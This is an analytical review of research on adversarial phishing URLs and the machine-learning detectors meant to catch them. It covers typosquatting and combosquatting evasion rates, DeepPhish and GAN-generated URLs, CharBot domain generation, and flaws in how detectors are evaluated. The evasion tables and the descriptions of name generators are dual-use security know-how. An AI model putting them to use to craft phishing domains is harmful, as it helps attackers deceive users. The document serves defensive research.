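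So roughly one altered URL in eight had an IP address that no real website could use. The others had random addresses too, while real sites cluster at a limited number of hosting companies. CURL-IP may have flagged some altered URLs because of their odd addresses rather than their hyphens. A phisher who registered `oak-street-bakery.example` would probably use an ordinary hosting company, so the address would look normal. Repeating the test without addresses, or with addresses from real phishing sites, would show how much the result depends on the random ones.

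### Is a hyphenated copy malicious?

All the hyphen tests assume that the altered URL should be labeled malicious. There is a reasonable argument for this when the seed belongs to a bank, because phishers do register such names, customers may not notice the hyphen, and the bank is unlikely to use the hyphenated name for its own login page.

The seeds, though, are benign URLs in general. Few phishers would gain anything from impersonating a neighbourhood bakery, and a second bakery could innocently own `oak-street-bakery.example`. The counts of squatted names showed that even names imitating famous brands rarely host phishing. The altered names in these tests host no pages, so nobody can check their labels.

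The tests also reverse the usual meaning of robustness. A robust image classifier gives the same answer before and after a tiny change, but the hyphen test rewards a classifier for changing its answer. It is odd to expect this of PMANet, which was trained to recover the original word after characters inside it were deleted, inserted and shuffled. A model that had learned this perfectly might treat `oak-street-bakery` as `oakstreetbakery` and classify it as harmless.

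PMANet may have caught the altered URLs for a simpler reason. The benign URLs in the GramBeddings set come from popular sites, while the malicious ones come from phishing feeds. If hyphenated domains are much more common in the feeds, any good classifier will learn to treat hyphens as a sign of phishing. That is a legitimate clue, but it would also make the classifier more likely to flag real businesses with hyphens in their names. The step in the recipe that swaps benign domains for malicious ones could also explain the result. If it inserts domains from known phishing URLs rather than the newly hyphenated names, part of the test is much easier than it appears.

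Comparing the neural networks with a simple rule that flags every hyphenated domain would help separate these explanations. The rule's score on the altered set would show how much the networks improve on it. Adding a few thousand legitimate hyphenated domains to the benign set would show how many the rule wrongly flags.

The table also lacks results at low false-positive rates, except for PMANet's at 0.1%. At that rate, the other transformers caught less than 70% of the malicious URLs, and the convolutional networks (sliding-filter models like URLNet) caught less than 50%. At its 6% false-positive rate, CURL-IP would be unusable in a browser. If 1 URL in 50,000 is phishing, about 1 in 3,000 of its alarms would be correct.

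Detection at such strict thresholds also varies widely between detectors without any attack. In *URL2Graph++*, five detectors trained on 32,000 URLs from the GramBeddings set caught between 3% and 70% of ordinary malicious URLs at an FPR of 0.1%, and none caught more than 17% at 0.01%. A detection rate for altered URLs at either threshold is therefore hard to interpret without the same detector's rate for ordinary ones. The test sets are too small to measure detection reliably at the stricter threshold. With 80,000 benign URLs, an FPR of 0.01% corresponds to eight false alarms, so a few unusual benign URLs could noticeably change the measured detection rate.

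## What happened when 41 detectors were tested on imitation-brand URLs?

The hyphen tests altered benign URLs of every kind, including those of sites that few phishers would imitate. Sabir and colleagues instead started from pages of the brands that phishers imitate most, and tested 41 detectors. The revised version of their study, *Reliability and Robustness analysis of Machine Learning based Phishing URL Detectors* (Sabir, Babar and colleagues, 2020), tested 50. In both versions, detectors that did well on ordinary URLs missed a large share of the imitations, but that share differs greatly between the versions.

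### How the test worked

The researchers couldn't find public code for the older kinds of detector, so they rebuilt them from published descriptions. They trained every model on 193,386 URLs, half of them phishing. For part of the legitimate half, they crawled 1,500 popular sites to collect full URLs, because lists of popular sites contain only home pages. If all the legitimate examples were home pages, a classifier could learn to treat any path as a sign of phishing.

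The first version had 35 traditional models, which paired seven standard classifiers with five kinds of input: 134 counts and ratios, words, words recorded separately for each part of the URL, word pairs, and character n-grams. The six neural networks were eXpose and five variants of URLNet. On ordinary URLs, the traditional models averaged 95.2% accuracy and the neural networks 97.7%.

The test started with 27,467 genuine URLs from the 100 sites that phishers imitated most often, such as PayPal, Netflix and Facebook. The researchers kept only pages with a form, since phishing pages usually ask the victim to enter information. A program then altered the domain, the path or the top-level domain without querying any detector, so the test represents an attacker with no access to the model. A URL with only its path changed would still lead to the brand's real site, so the URLs in the path group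 also have an altered domain.

Every crafted URL had to meet three conditions. It had to have valid syntax. It had to contain the brand's domain name or differ from the seed by fewer edits than 10% of the seed's length, a limit the revised version tightened to a single edit. The domain seller GoDaddy also had to list the name as available, typically for about $12 a year.

The availability check excludes names that phishers have already used, which might therefore be in the training data. But it also removes many of the most attractive imitations, because someone has already registered them. For Netflix, 347 of the 848 generated names were taken.

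### Misspelled brands and added words

The table gives the median share of crafted URLs that the 50 models in the revised version missed, with invented examples based on Mailwren.

| Change | Invented example | Median share missed |
|---|---|---|
| One letter left out | `mailwen.example` | 100% |
| Dot inside the brand name | `mail.wren.example` | 100% |
| Hyphen inside the brand name | `mai-lwren.example` | over 90% |
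| Brand name repeated | `mailwren-mailwren.example` | 87% |
| Related word added, brand also in the path | `mailwren-parcel.example/mailwren` | 71% |
| Different top-level domain | `mailwren.test` | 52% or 61% |
| Brand as a subdomain of a related word | `mailwren.parcel.example` | 41% |
| Related word added | `mailwren-parcel.example` | 38% |

The paper gives two figures for top-level domains, although that group contains only one kind of change. Two other figures also conflict. The median model missed 72% of the URLs with altered domains, but when the researchers grouped the models by classifier, every group's median was above 92%. Both can't be true of the same models and URLs. Small differences between rows are therefore not very reliable, but the gap between character changes and added words is large and appears in both versions. The median for character changes was 97% in the first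 version.

Sabir and colleagues expected this gap because altering letters produces strings absent from the training data. An added word leaves the brand name whole, so a model trained on many phishing URLs with that name can still respond to it.

The changes that evaded detection most often are rare in real phishing, where combosquatting is far more common than typosquatting. The last two rows cover the kind of names phishers prefer, and the median model missed about four in ten of those. That is a poor result for models with a clean accuracy above 95%, but far from total failure.

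Misspelled URLs do fool people, a question the researchers left for later work. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) describes an experiment in which the control group could check a link only by hovering over it and reading the small text the browser displays. Of these participants, 60% fell for a misspelled PayPal address and 90% for misspelled Microsoft and Google addresses. A one-letter change is therefore a realistic attack, even if phishers seldom use it.

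### Copies missed and originals flagged

A detector can lower its evasion rate by flagging more URLs. In the first version, models using counts and ratios had the lowest average evasion rate, 58.6%, despite the lowest accuracy on ordinary URLs. The researchers found that these models also flagged 40% of the genuine seeds and concluded that the low rate couldn't be trusted. In the revised version, one such model, a support vector machine, had an evasion rate of zero because it flagged every URL, crafted or genuine.

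The revised version reports both errors for each model. The table shows averages calculated from those results, next to the first version's averages.

| Input | Copies missed, first version | Copies missed, revised | Genuine seeds flagged, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and ratios | 59% | 59% | 41% |
| Words | 69% | 46% | 49% |
| Word pairs | 69% | 43% | 45% |
| Character n-grams | 62% | 41% | 43% |
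| Words by part of the URL | 76% | 81% | no figure |
| Neural networks | 68% | 39% | 44% |
| Counts and ratios, plus outside records | not tested | 23% | 26% |

In the revised version, the neural networks caught 61% of the copies and flagged 44% of the originals, so they barely separated the two. The median model falsely flagged only 2.5% of ordinary benign URLs. Sabir and colleagues blame training data in which the names of popular targets and words like `login` occur mostly in phishing URLs.

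The share of genuine pages that a detector flags also depends on the sample. eXpose flagged 50% of 400 seeds in the first version and 48% in the main test of the revised version. In a side experiment with 1,080 seeds, attack tools designed for ordinary text skipped 79% because eXpose had already misclassified them.

Sabir and colleagues report a false-positive rate of zero for models using words by part of the URL, and interpret it as correct recognition of benign URLs. However, the test appears to have contained no genuine URLs, because only then would accuracy and the share of copies missed add up to 100%, within rounding, for all seven models. The test therefore can't be used to measure their false alarms. These models did miss the most copies in both versions, with one missing 97%.

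The best model on ordinary URLs, which used boosted decision trees on character n-grams, caught 98.6% of phishing URLs and flagged 1.3% of benign ones. At the base rate in the 2019 browser data, only about 1 in 680 of its alarms would be correct. A browser would need a stricter threshold, which would probably let more imitation-brand URLs through.

### Why the headline score fell to 0.02

The revised abstract summarizes the damage with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a score that is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. Its median fell from 0.92 on ordinary URLs to 0.02 on the test with crafted URLs. With $t$ for the TPR, $f$ for the FPR, $p$ for the malicious share of the test set and $g$ for the share of all URLs flagged,

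$$\text{MCC}=(t-f)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{g(1-g)}}$$

When the malicious share $p$ of a test set is close to 1, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, which lowers the score of almost any detector. The published percentages imply about 280 genuine seeds and roughly 35,000 crafted URLs, so $p$ was about 0.992, compared with 0.5 in the ordinary test set.

The effect of the unbalanced test set is clearest for a nearest-neighbour model that used outside records as well as counts. The model missed only 11% of the copies and flagged 2.5% of the genuine seeds, but its MCC was 0.24. With equal numbers of copies and genuine seeds, the same error rates would give an MCC of about 0.87. The best n-gram model would rise only from 0.025 to about 0.14. The imbalance therefore exaggerates the fall in scores, but most of the purely lexical models would still score badly on a balanced test set.

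The nearest-neighbour model's success is also doubtful. It used outside records such as the domain's age, name servers, certificate and response time, but the crafted names in the test were unregistered, so most of those records couldn't exist. A model could catch these names just by noticing that the records were missing. A phisher who registered one of the names would create new records, and the test doesn't show how the model would respond to them.

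### Why the two versions disagree

The median traditional model missed 42.0% of the copies in the revised version, and the median neural network missed 38.2%. The first version reported average evasion rates of 66.9% and 68.0%. Better tuning may explain some of the improvement, since the first version used default settings for most of the traditional models and the revised version searched for good settings.

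A change in the mix of URLs could explain more of the difference. In the first version, the median evasion rates were about 70% for domain changes, 70% for path changes and 55% for top-level domains. Equal numbers of each would give an overall rate of about 65%, close to the reported one. The same calculation for the revised version gives about 64%, far above the reported 42%. Its overall rates are close to the 38% and 41% for names with an added word, so such names may have made up most of that test set. The paper doesn't give the proportions, so the rates for individual changes are more useful than either overall rate.

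The program generated 1,742,242 test URLs on only 34,441 host names, or about 50 for each, so a model that misclassifies a URL because of its host name can repeat the error dozens of times.

In the first version of their paper, Sabir and colleagues advised developers to prefer character-based inputs to word-based ones, but they dropped this advice in the revision. They had found the opposite for some neural networks, and the table shows little difference between character n-grams and words.

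### Less famous brands

The first version also included 30,000 URLs that imitated 107 less-targeted sites, mainly Australian shops. These evaded the original models 85% of the time on average, compared with 66% for the famous brands. The researchers also compared imitations of Netflix with imitations of Wish, an online marketplace, on three of the more resistant models. More than 94% of the Wish imitations evaded all three. Two missed fewer than 5% of the Netflix imitations, but the third, eXpose, failed to catch either brand's.

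This is probably the study's most worrying result, because a phisher can choose a brand that the training data barely covers. But the size of the gap is uncertain. The revised paper's examples of less-targeted seeds are bare site names, while the famous-brand seeds were pages with forms. The models flagged every seed containing `login`. If the less-targeted seeds were home pages, their imitations would have lacked paths with that word, and some of the gap could come from the type of page rather than the fame of the brand.

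### Labels without pages

As in the hyphen tests, the crafted names are only assumed to be malicious. The assumption is more reasonable here because every seed is a brand that phishers imitate, but it is weaker for brands that are also ordinary words. One seed brand was Office, and the program added related words to brand names, but a furniture shop could innocently own a name that joins `office` to another word.

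As evidence for the labels, the revised abstract states that 63.94% of the generated names that somebody had already registered, which were 13% of all generated names, were used for malicious purposes. But that total includes names that the brand or a brand-protection company had registered, names that redirected to the brand's own site, and names for sale. Protected names alone account for about 17 of the 64 percentage points.

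The first version's test of commercial services is even less informative. In March 2020, the researchers looked up 20,000 of the generated host names on Google Safe Browsing and VirusTotal. The names had just passed the availability check, so almost none had an owner or a page for the services to find. Google flagged two and VirusTotal flagged one. The original abstract concludes that these services can't detect such URLs, but the revised abstract omits this claim.

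One of the two names that Google flagged does support the study in another way, because the program can evidently produce names that other people also choose. The name combined a bank's name with a short word. Somebody registered it on 14 March 2020, after the program had generated it, and by 28 March it was on seven blacklists.

### Similar tests

Sabir and colleagues released their code, trained models and crafted URLs, so other researchers can rerun the test. Later detector papers, such as *URL2Graph++*, have generally used the hyphen test instead. The nearest comparisons come from studies with different designs.

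*A Lightweight Hybrid MLP-Based Framework for Real-Time Phishing URL Detection* (2026) reports almost the opposite result. A model using 16 URL features kept a detection rate above 98.7% under five kinds of simulated manipulation, and its accuracy fell by at most 0.54 percentage points. But the test altered 5,000 ordinary phishing and legitimate URLs rather than imitating the login pages of well-known brands. A phishing URL with a few altered characters may still have an odd domain ending, a long path and other signs of phishing, while a close copy of a bank's address has few of them. Both results could therefore be correct.

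Losses were also smaller in *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022), where the most realistic attacks on phishing-website detectors reduced performance by 3% to 10% and some detectors showed no significant loss. These detectors examine websites as well as their URLs, so changing the URL may leave much of what they examine unchanged.

*Gravity Falls* (2026) avoids the problem of assumed labels by testing existing detectors of machine-generated names on domains from a real text-message phishing campaign. The detectors did best on random-looking strings and worse on names that joined dictionary words or combined a brand with a themed word. This is consistent with Sabir and colleagues' conclusion that plausible words help a malicious name escape detection, although detectors trained to find random-looking names could be expected to miss names made of real words.

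## Do URLs written by generative models evade detectors?

Sabir and colleagues built their imitation URLs with fixed rules, such as leaving out a letter or adding a word. A phisher could instead train a model on existing URLs and have it write new ones. In the best-known experiment of this kind, DeepPhish, one attacker's evasion rate rose from 0.69% to 20.9%, but the lower figure is based on only seven URLs that evaded detection.

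### What each kind of generator writes

A recurrent network reads text one character at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. The usual version is the long short-term memory network (LSTM). To write, it estimates how likely each possible next character is,

$$P(c_t \mid c_1,\dots,c_{t-1}),$$

picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. After `/accoun`, a network trained on URLs would give `t` a high probability. The output is a stream of characters, and nothing guarantees that it contains valid URLs, so another program has to cut it up and discard the unusable pieces.

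A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks. The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into fake examples, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an example $x$ is real. They train against each other:

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The discriminator raises this value by telling real examples from fake ones, and the generator lowers it by producing fakes that pass as real. The generator produces text if the examples are URLs, but if they are lists of feature values, it produces more such lists, which can't be used as URLs.

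Imitating phishing URLs well doesn't help a phisher evade detection. A GAN trained only on phishing URLs learns to write typical ones, which a good classifier should catch. An attack also needs some information about which URLs the classifier lets through.

A large language model is already trained on an enormous amount of text, so a phisher can ask it for URLs without collecting examples or training a model. It can write complete addresses, including the host name, in most languages. The phisher has to check whether a name is still for sale, because that can't be determined from the model's training.

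### The DeepPhish experiment

Correa Bahnsen's *DeepPhish* describes a 2018 experiment at the security company Cyxtera in which an LSTM wrote URLs in the style of real phishers. The team started with 1,146,441 confirmed phishing URLs from PhishTank. To find URLs by the same attacker, it picked a hacked site with many reports, searched other sites for words that recurred in its paths, and compared the pages by eye.

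This produced two groups, which SecurityWeek's *DeepPhish Project Shows Malicious AI is Not as Dangerous as Feared* calls the Purple Rain Gang (106 domains) and the Maple Gang. Both targeted financial institutions. Each "gang" could be several criminals, since people who use the same ready-made phishing kit may leave the same folder names.

The team also trained its own detector, another LSTM, on a million phishing URLs from PhishTank and a million legitimate ones. In cross-validation, it caught 98.9% of phishing URLs. Its precision of 98.6% implies that it flagged about 1.4% of benign URLs, which is far too many for use in a browser.

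The researchers ran each gang's URLs through this detector and kept the ones it missed. They joined those URLs into a single text, trained the generating network on it and used it to generate more text. They then cut the output into paths, removed any with characters that weren't allowed, and attached the rest to domains the gang had already hacked, so the model generated only the part after the host name.

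The detector missed 0.69% of the Purple Rain Gang's real URLs and 20.90% of the generated ones. For the Maple Gang, it missed 4.91% of the real URLs and 36.28% of the generated ones.

The starting rates correspond to about 7 missed URLs out of 1,009 real ones for the Purple Rain Gang and about 5 out of 102 for the Maple Gang. Even if every URL were an independent trial, the true rate could be from 0.3% to 1.4% for Purple Rain and from 1.6% to 11% for Maple. The increase could then be between 15 and 75 times for Purple Rain and between 3 and 23 times for Maple. URLs from one campaign resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger. The slides don't give the number of generated URLs, so the higher rates are also hard to judge.

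The starting rates may also be too low. The detector missed 1.1% of phishing URLs in cross-validation but only 0.24% of the whole PhishTank collection, probably because it had trained on many of the URLs in the collection. If so, the test compared URLs that the detector had partly memorised with new ones, and some of the increase would have appeared with any new URLs. The hacked domains would have reduced the increase, because the detector had probably seen them labelled as phishing.

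The network had very little training text. The three training URLs on the slides average 58 characters, so the Purple Rain Gang's seven missed URLs would total about 400. A network can learn little from that except to repeat it with mistakes, and the sample output fits that description. One training path was `/atendimento/menu-opcoes-fone-facil`, with Portuguese words for customer service and a phone menu. The generated path began `/arendipemto/nenu-opcines-fone-facil`, six character edits away, and continued with garbled fragments of other paths.

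The result also depends on a single detector, which was used both to select the training URLs and to test the generated ones. An attacker would need many verdicts from the target system to do the same. SecurityWeek reports that Cyxtera later retrained the detector and reduced the attack's success, but gives no figure.

### DeepPhish URLs and other detectors

In the first version of their study, Sabir and colleagues also tested their 41 detectors on URLs from DeepPhish. The six neural networks missed 14.2% of them on average, and the 35 traditional models missed 25.7%. In the revised version, the same six kinds of network missed an average of about 2.5% of ordinary phishing URLs. So the DeepPhish URLs were harder to detect than ordinary ones, but most detectors still caught most of them.

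A support vector machine that used counts and ratios did worst, missing 81% of the generated URLs. This is weak evidence about DeepPhish, because the same model had already missed 29% of ordinary phishing URLs.

The networks that read only characters did best. URLNet's character version missed 7.6% and eXpose missed 8.3%, while two versions that relied on words missed 18.6% and 21.6%. This gap is consistent with the garbled output, since `arendipemto` is an unknown word to a word-based network but still contains `end`, `ndi` and other pieces of `atendimento`.

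Sabir and colleagues found that their own rule-made URLs evaded the same detectors about two-thirds of the time, and concluded that their attack was stronger. But the two sets test different abilities. The rule-made URLs imitate the login pages of famous brands on newly invented domains, while the DeepPhish URLs are new paths on hacked sites, so much of the gap in evasion rates probably comes from the host names.

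It isn't certain that the model wrote the URLs in this test. Every published DeepPhish percentage matches a whole number of URLs out of 1,007, only two fewer than the Purple Rain Gang's 1,009 real URLs. Sabir and colleagues describe the URLs as generated, and the network may have written about one for each original. If they tested the gang's real URLs by mistake, the result would only show how well their detectors handled an unfamiliar Portuguese-language campaign.

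The revised version criticises earlier neural attacks for not checking whether the URLs had valid syntax, what the domain names would cost or whether the URLs would deceive anyone. This is only partly fair to DeepPhish, which filtered its paths and needed no new domains. However, its attack works only while the phisher still controls the hacked sites, and sites already on PhishTank may also be on blacklists.

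### GANs that produce features

AlEroud and Karabatis (2020) used a GAN to attack a phishing URL classifier. According to Sabir and colleagues, the classifier used distance-based features, such as how closely a URL resembles known brands, and the GAN worked on binarized feature vectors, which are lists of yes-or-no properties of a URL. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes the GAN's output as phishing URLs, but by Sabir and colleagues' account it consisted of feature vectors, not URLs.

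Suppose a classifier checks whether the host name has more than 20 characters, whether it contains a hyphen and whether it is within one edit of `mailwren`. The GAN might find that the classifier labels a URL with all three features as benign. But a name within one edit of `mailwren` has at most nine characters, so the combination is impossible if the classifier compares the whole host name with `mailwren`. If it compares only one label, the remaining characters could be in the subdomain or ending.

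Like other attacks on feature values, this one shows that the classifier misses some malicious combinations of values, but not that a real URL can have them. The attacker also needs to know which features the classifier uses.

*CharBot* (Peck, Nie and colleagues, 2019) reports that Anand and colleagues used GANs to generate phishing URLs and that Burns and colleagues used them to generate phishing domains. Both groups wanted extra training data for detectors, so their results show whether the fakes were useful for training, not whether they could evade a detector.

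### A two-character rule against a GAN

The clearest comparison between a learned generator and a simple rule comes from malware. Some malware uses a domain generation algorithm (DGA) to compute a long list of domain names every day. The criminal registers one, and infected computers try the names until they reach it. Because the list changes daily, blocking old names doesn't help, so researchers train classifiers to recognise generated names from their characters.

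Anderson and colleagues built a GAN, DeepDGA, to generate domain names. Peck and colleagues compared it with CharBot, a rule that takes a popular domain name, changes two characters at random and adds a common ending. For example, `mailwren` might become `maklw4en`. An eight-letter name has 28 pairs of positions and 36 alternatives for each character, which gives about 36,000 variants before counting endings, so few of them are already registered. The researchers checked 500 names from each generator and found that all of CharBot's and 499 of DeepDGA's were unregistered. Changing only one character made names harder to detect, but more of them were already registered.

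The researchers tested a recurrent network, LSTM.MI, and two random forests, B-RF and FANCI, which use features such as length and entropy. They trained each classifier on a million domain names generated by real malware and a million benign ones. They used two benign sets, one from a list of popular sites and the other from DNS traffic.

| Classifier | Benign training names | False-positive rate | Ordinary malware names caught | CharBot names caught | DeepDGA names caught |
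|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM.MI | popular sites | 0.1% | 96.8% | 5.6% | 34.0% |
| LSTM.MI | DNS traffic | 0.1% | 82.0% | 15.3% | 6.2% |
| B-RF | popular sites | 0.1% | 85.7% | 1.7% | 6.6% |
| B-RF | DNS traffic | 0.1% | 82.8% | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| FANCI | popular sites | 1% | 74.5% | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| FANCI | DNS traffic | 1% | 74.1% | 21.4% | 5.4% |

The simple rule and the GAN both evaded all three classifiers most of the time. The simple rule did better than the GAN when the benign examples were popular sites, but the GAN did better against every classifier when they were names from DNS traffic. Which generator evades better therefore depends on the benign examples the classifier learned from.

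Name length may explain the reversal. Peck and colleagues found that CharBot's names are about as long as those of popular sites, while DeepDGA's names and those in the DNS traffic are much longer on average. A classifier trained on many long benign names may be more likely to accept a long generated one.

They also give a broader reason for CharBot's success: two changes leave most statistical properties of a popular name intact. Any list of legitimate names could serve as the starting point, so they doubt that a classifier using only the name can solve the problem. Results for a third generator, DeceptionDGA, support this. It uses knowledge of a classifier's features, yet evaded LSTM.MI only slightly more often than CharBot, which uses none. When trained on popular sites, LSTM.MI caught 4.0% of DeceptionDGA's names at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

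CharBot is also about 40 times smaller than DeepDGA, an advantage for code that has to fit inside malware. The size difference doesn't matter to a phisher, who can generate names on any computer.

The comparison only partly applies to phishing. Only computers look up DGA names, so `maklw4en` works as well as any other, but a phishing victim might notice that it isn't Mailwren. The classifiers had also trained on malware names, many of them random-looking, which wouldn't have taught them to treat a slightly misspelled brand as malicious. Still, the phishing detectors that Sabir and colleagues tested missed nearly all URLs with small character changes in the domain, so training on phishing doesn't seem to solve the problem.

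### What is known about language models

There is little evidence about URLs written by large language models. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report testing a stated sample of them against a named lexical detector and checking that the domain names could be registered.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari write that generative AI has produced URLs "virtually indistinguishable to both users and traditional detection tools". They cite a rise of more than 4,000% in phishing since 2022 and a nearly 50% increase in attacks that evade detection. Neither figure separates AI-written URLs from others, and Hasan and BusiReddyGari note that AI-generated phishing made up only a small fraction of the attacks that bypassed filters in 2024. Their experiment tests how well language models detect phishing URLs and does not measure how well the models write them.

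*Web Phishing Net (WPN)* (2025) claims that its method detects campaigns of targeted URLs written with generative AI. The method groups similar URLs without labels, so it can flag a whole campaign at once. That could work if a model writes many similar URLs for the same campaign. But a URL contains no record of its author, so anyone who claims to have caught AI-written URLs in real traffic needs other evidence that a model wrote them.

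Research on AI-written phishing has concentrated on messages. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of phishing written by language models, selected 56 studies from 10,400 search results. Nearly all of the studies are about emails, text messages, phone calls or conversations. The review's overview lists URLs as a subject for only one, which also covers emails. Its scope included URL strings but excluded domain registration, and its searches centred on phishing content, so it could have missed a study of model-written domain names. The review is reasonable evidence that the subject has received little attention, but it does not show that nobody has studied it.

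The older results are a poor guide to what current models can do. DeepPhish's network learned from a few hundred characters and couldn't correctly spell words from its training data. A current language model could easily write a clean path or a plausible company name. But correct spelling wouldn't necessarily help it evade detection, because some detectors handle garbled words worse than real ones.

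### What learning adds to a rule

DeepPhish does not compare its network with a simple baseline, such as a short program that changes six random letters in each old path and joins the pieces in a new order. If the program's paths had evaded the detector as often as the network's did, the learning would have added nothing. Judging by the sample output, the difference would probably have been small.

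A phisher on a hacked site can also get a path easily without a generator, by reusing an existing folder or copying a path from a harmless site, much as the attack by Rasheed and colleagues did. A generator would have to work better than these methods to be worth the trouble.

A model can help more with new domains, because the choice of words matters. Sabir and colleagues' rule-based program already used a little machine learning to choose words. For each brand, it used a word-embedding model, which represents words as vectors learned from web text, to find 20 related words, and joined each one to the brand's name. These URLs were among the easiest to detect, and detectors missed far fewer of them than of URLs with altered characters.

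That doesn't show a language model would do badly. The embedding model chose words such as `operated` and `ai-assisted` for a games shop, which would hardly persuade anyone to log in. A language model could pick words that suit the brand and the story in the message, such as `refund` or `delivery`. These may fool more people, but phishers already use them, so a classifier trained on recent phishing has probably seen them many times. A phisher could ask the model for less obvious words, but they would be somewhat less persuasive.

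Generating URLs with a model doesn't make the domains any cheaper either. Sabir and colleagues' program needed only 23 milliseconds per URL, so the main expense is registering the names, which costs the same whether a rule or a model suggested them.

A language model could still remove the patterns that sometimes appear in domain names bought in bulk, because it can write a hundred names with no shared word or structure. A phisher could do this for small local brands as easily as for famous ones, and imitations of less famous brands evaded Sabir and colleagues' detectors more often. This seems the most plausible way for language models to lower detection rates, but it is untested.

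A useful test would compare three sets of URLs for the same brands: real phishing URLs that weren't in the detector's training data, URLs generated by rules, and URLs written by a model. The domain names would all have to be available at a similar price. Each detector would need to use the same threshold for all three sets, and people would need to judge which URLs they would trust. Without the rule-generated set, a high evasion rate for the model's URLs could just mean that the detector misses any URL unlike its training data.

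## Why do detectors that score 99% fail on new URLs?

Many of the crafted URLs in the earlier tests got past the classifier because they were unlike its training data. High scores on ordinary URLs did not reveal this weakness. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* reports 99.82% accuracy for a lexical model that missed 59 of 24,601 phishing URLs and wrongly flagged 20 of 20,295 benign ones. *A Lightweight Hybrid MLP-Based Framework for Real-Time Phishing URL Detection* reports 99.24% for a small neural network with 16 inputs, mostly counts and ratios.

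In *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threat Detection* (2025), three standard classifiers reached between 99.9% and 100% accuracy on 3,000 test samples with email and URL features. The researchers suspected that their models had overfitted or benefited from artifacts in the data.

Better data can remove errors caused by such artifacts, but not errors that occur because a URL's text contains too little evidence about the page. An accuracy figure doesn't show how many errors are of each kind.

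### Shortcuts in the training data

A classifier learns whatever separates the two classes in its training data, even if the difference has nothing to do with phishing. Suppose the benign examples are `mailwren.example` and `oakstreetbakery.example`, and the phishing examples are `examplebank-verify.example/account` and `freesites.example/u/4821/signin`. Counting slashes separates them perfectly. A model that learns this rule will flag Mailwren's real tracking page at `mailwren.example/track/parcel` and pass a phishing page at the root of a new domain.

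Real datasets have had this fault. *A Comprehensive Reexamination of Phishing Research from the Security Perspective* (Das, Baki and colleagues, 2019) points out that popular-site lists such as Alexa's contain only domain names, while phishing feeds contain complete URLs, which can inflate results. *PhishMatch* takes features only from host names because of the same problem with DMOZ, a now-closed web directory. This removes the shortcut but also discards the path, the only part of the URL that an intruder on a hacked site can write.

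Another solution is to collect better benign URLs. GVIS's *Phishing Index Login URL Dataset (PILU-60K)* contains 20,000 legitimate home pages, 20,000 legitimate login pages and 20,000 phishing URLs. Researchers can train a model on the home pages and check how many legitimate login pages it flags as phishing.

A detector can learn to rely on even a URL's prefix. According to *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline*, a lexical model trained mostly on URLs starting with `www` classifies the bare address `google.com` as phishing. *Look Before You Leap* (2020) removed `http://`, `https://` and `www` from every URL to prevent this kind of error.

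Both models with 99% scores used PhiUSIIL, a public collection of 134,850 legitimate and 100,945 phishing URLs (UCI Machine Learning Repository, *PhiUSIIL Phishing URL (Website)*, 2024). The 16-input network's published accuracy, precision and recall are consistent only if "recall" means the share of legitimate URLs that it recognised. On that reading, it caught 98.3% of phishing URLs and flagged 0.05% of benign ones. In its own test, eXpose caught only 84% while flagging 0.1% of benign URLs. A model that uses a few counts is unlikely to beat eXpose by that much on real traffic, so PhiUSIIL is probably an easy test.

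### Balanced classes

Many datasets have about as many phishing URLs as benign ones, which makes weak clues look strong. For a clue $w$ in a URL,

$$\frac{P(\text{phishing}\mid w)}{P(\text{benign}\mid w)}=\frac{P(w\mid\text{phishing})}{P(w\mid\text{benign})}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the phishing share of the data. Suppose the word `secure` is in 6% of phishing URLs and 1% of benign ones. In a balanced dataset, 86% of URLs with `secure` are phishing, so a model learns to flag the word. If 1 URL in 100 is phishing, the figure drops to about 6%.

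An operator can partly correct for this by raising the threshold. But researchers often balance a dataset by discarding benign URLs, though a model needs them to learn how varied harmless addresses are. *Enhance the machine learning algorithm performance in phishing detection with keyword features* (2025) describes an experiment that used 9,965 phishing URLs from a 2016 dataset and kept only 10,000 of its 35,378 legitimate ones. A random fifth of the URLs, including about 2,000 benign ones, became the test set. One false alarm among those 2,000 is an FPR of 0.05%, so the test couldn't show whether a detector meets a 0.01% limit.

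Testing the same model on balanced and imbalanced data shows most clearly how much the share of phishing URLs affects its scores. Hasan and BusiReddyGari gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, URLs from PhiUSIIL without any labelled examples. On 10,000 URLs, half of them phishing, it reached 87.5% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.88. On a sample of 1,000 with 10 phishing URLs, accuracy rose to 91.7%, but F1, averaged over the two classes, fell to 0.56. The published figures imply that the model caught 8 of the 10 phishing URLs and wrongly flagged 81 of the other 990, so about 1 alarm in 11 was correct.

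A high share of phishing pages can also hide differences between detectors. Dalton and colleagues compared a linear model with a fine-tuned text model, using both the URL and the page's HTML. When 24% of pages were phishing, the linear model had an average precision (a summary of precision over all detection rates) of 0.96 and the text model 0.98. When 0.05% were phishing, they scored 0.22 and 0.61.

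### Campaigns on both sides of a random split

Researchers usually hold back a random fifth or so of their URLs for testing. If a phisher sent 100 victims links that differed only in a code, such as `examplebank-verify.example/a1` and `examplebank-verify.example/a2`, about 80 of the links would go into the training set and 20 into the test set. A model could get the 20 right by memorising `examplebank-verify`, but that would not help it detect the phisher's next domain.

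With a fifth of the URLs held back, the chance that a campaign of $n$ URLs lands in both sets is

$$1-0.8^n-0.2^n$$

If a dataset is split randomly into 80% training and 20% test data, the chance that a group of similar URLs ends up in both sets is 32% for a group of two, 89% for ten and over 99% for thirty. Removing exact duplicates doesn't prevent this, because the URLs differ slightly.

The *Lightweight* paper may also have left exact duplicates in its data. It reports removing 1,247 duplicates and 892 invalid URLs, which leaves 233,656, but its listed training and test sets add up to 235,795, the size of the collection before cleaning. This could be a mistake in the write-up. Even if it isn't, so few duplicates would hardly change the score, and near-duplicates from the same campaign matter more.

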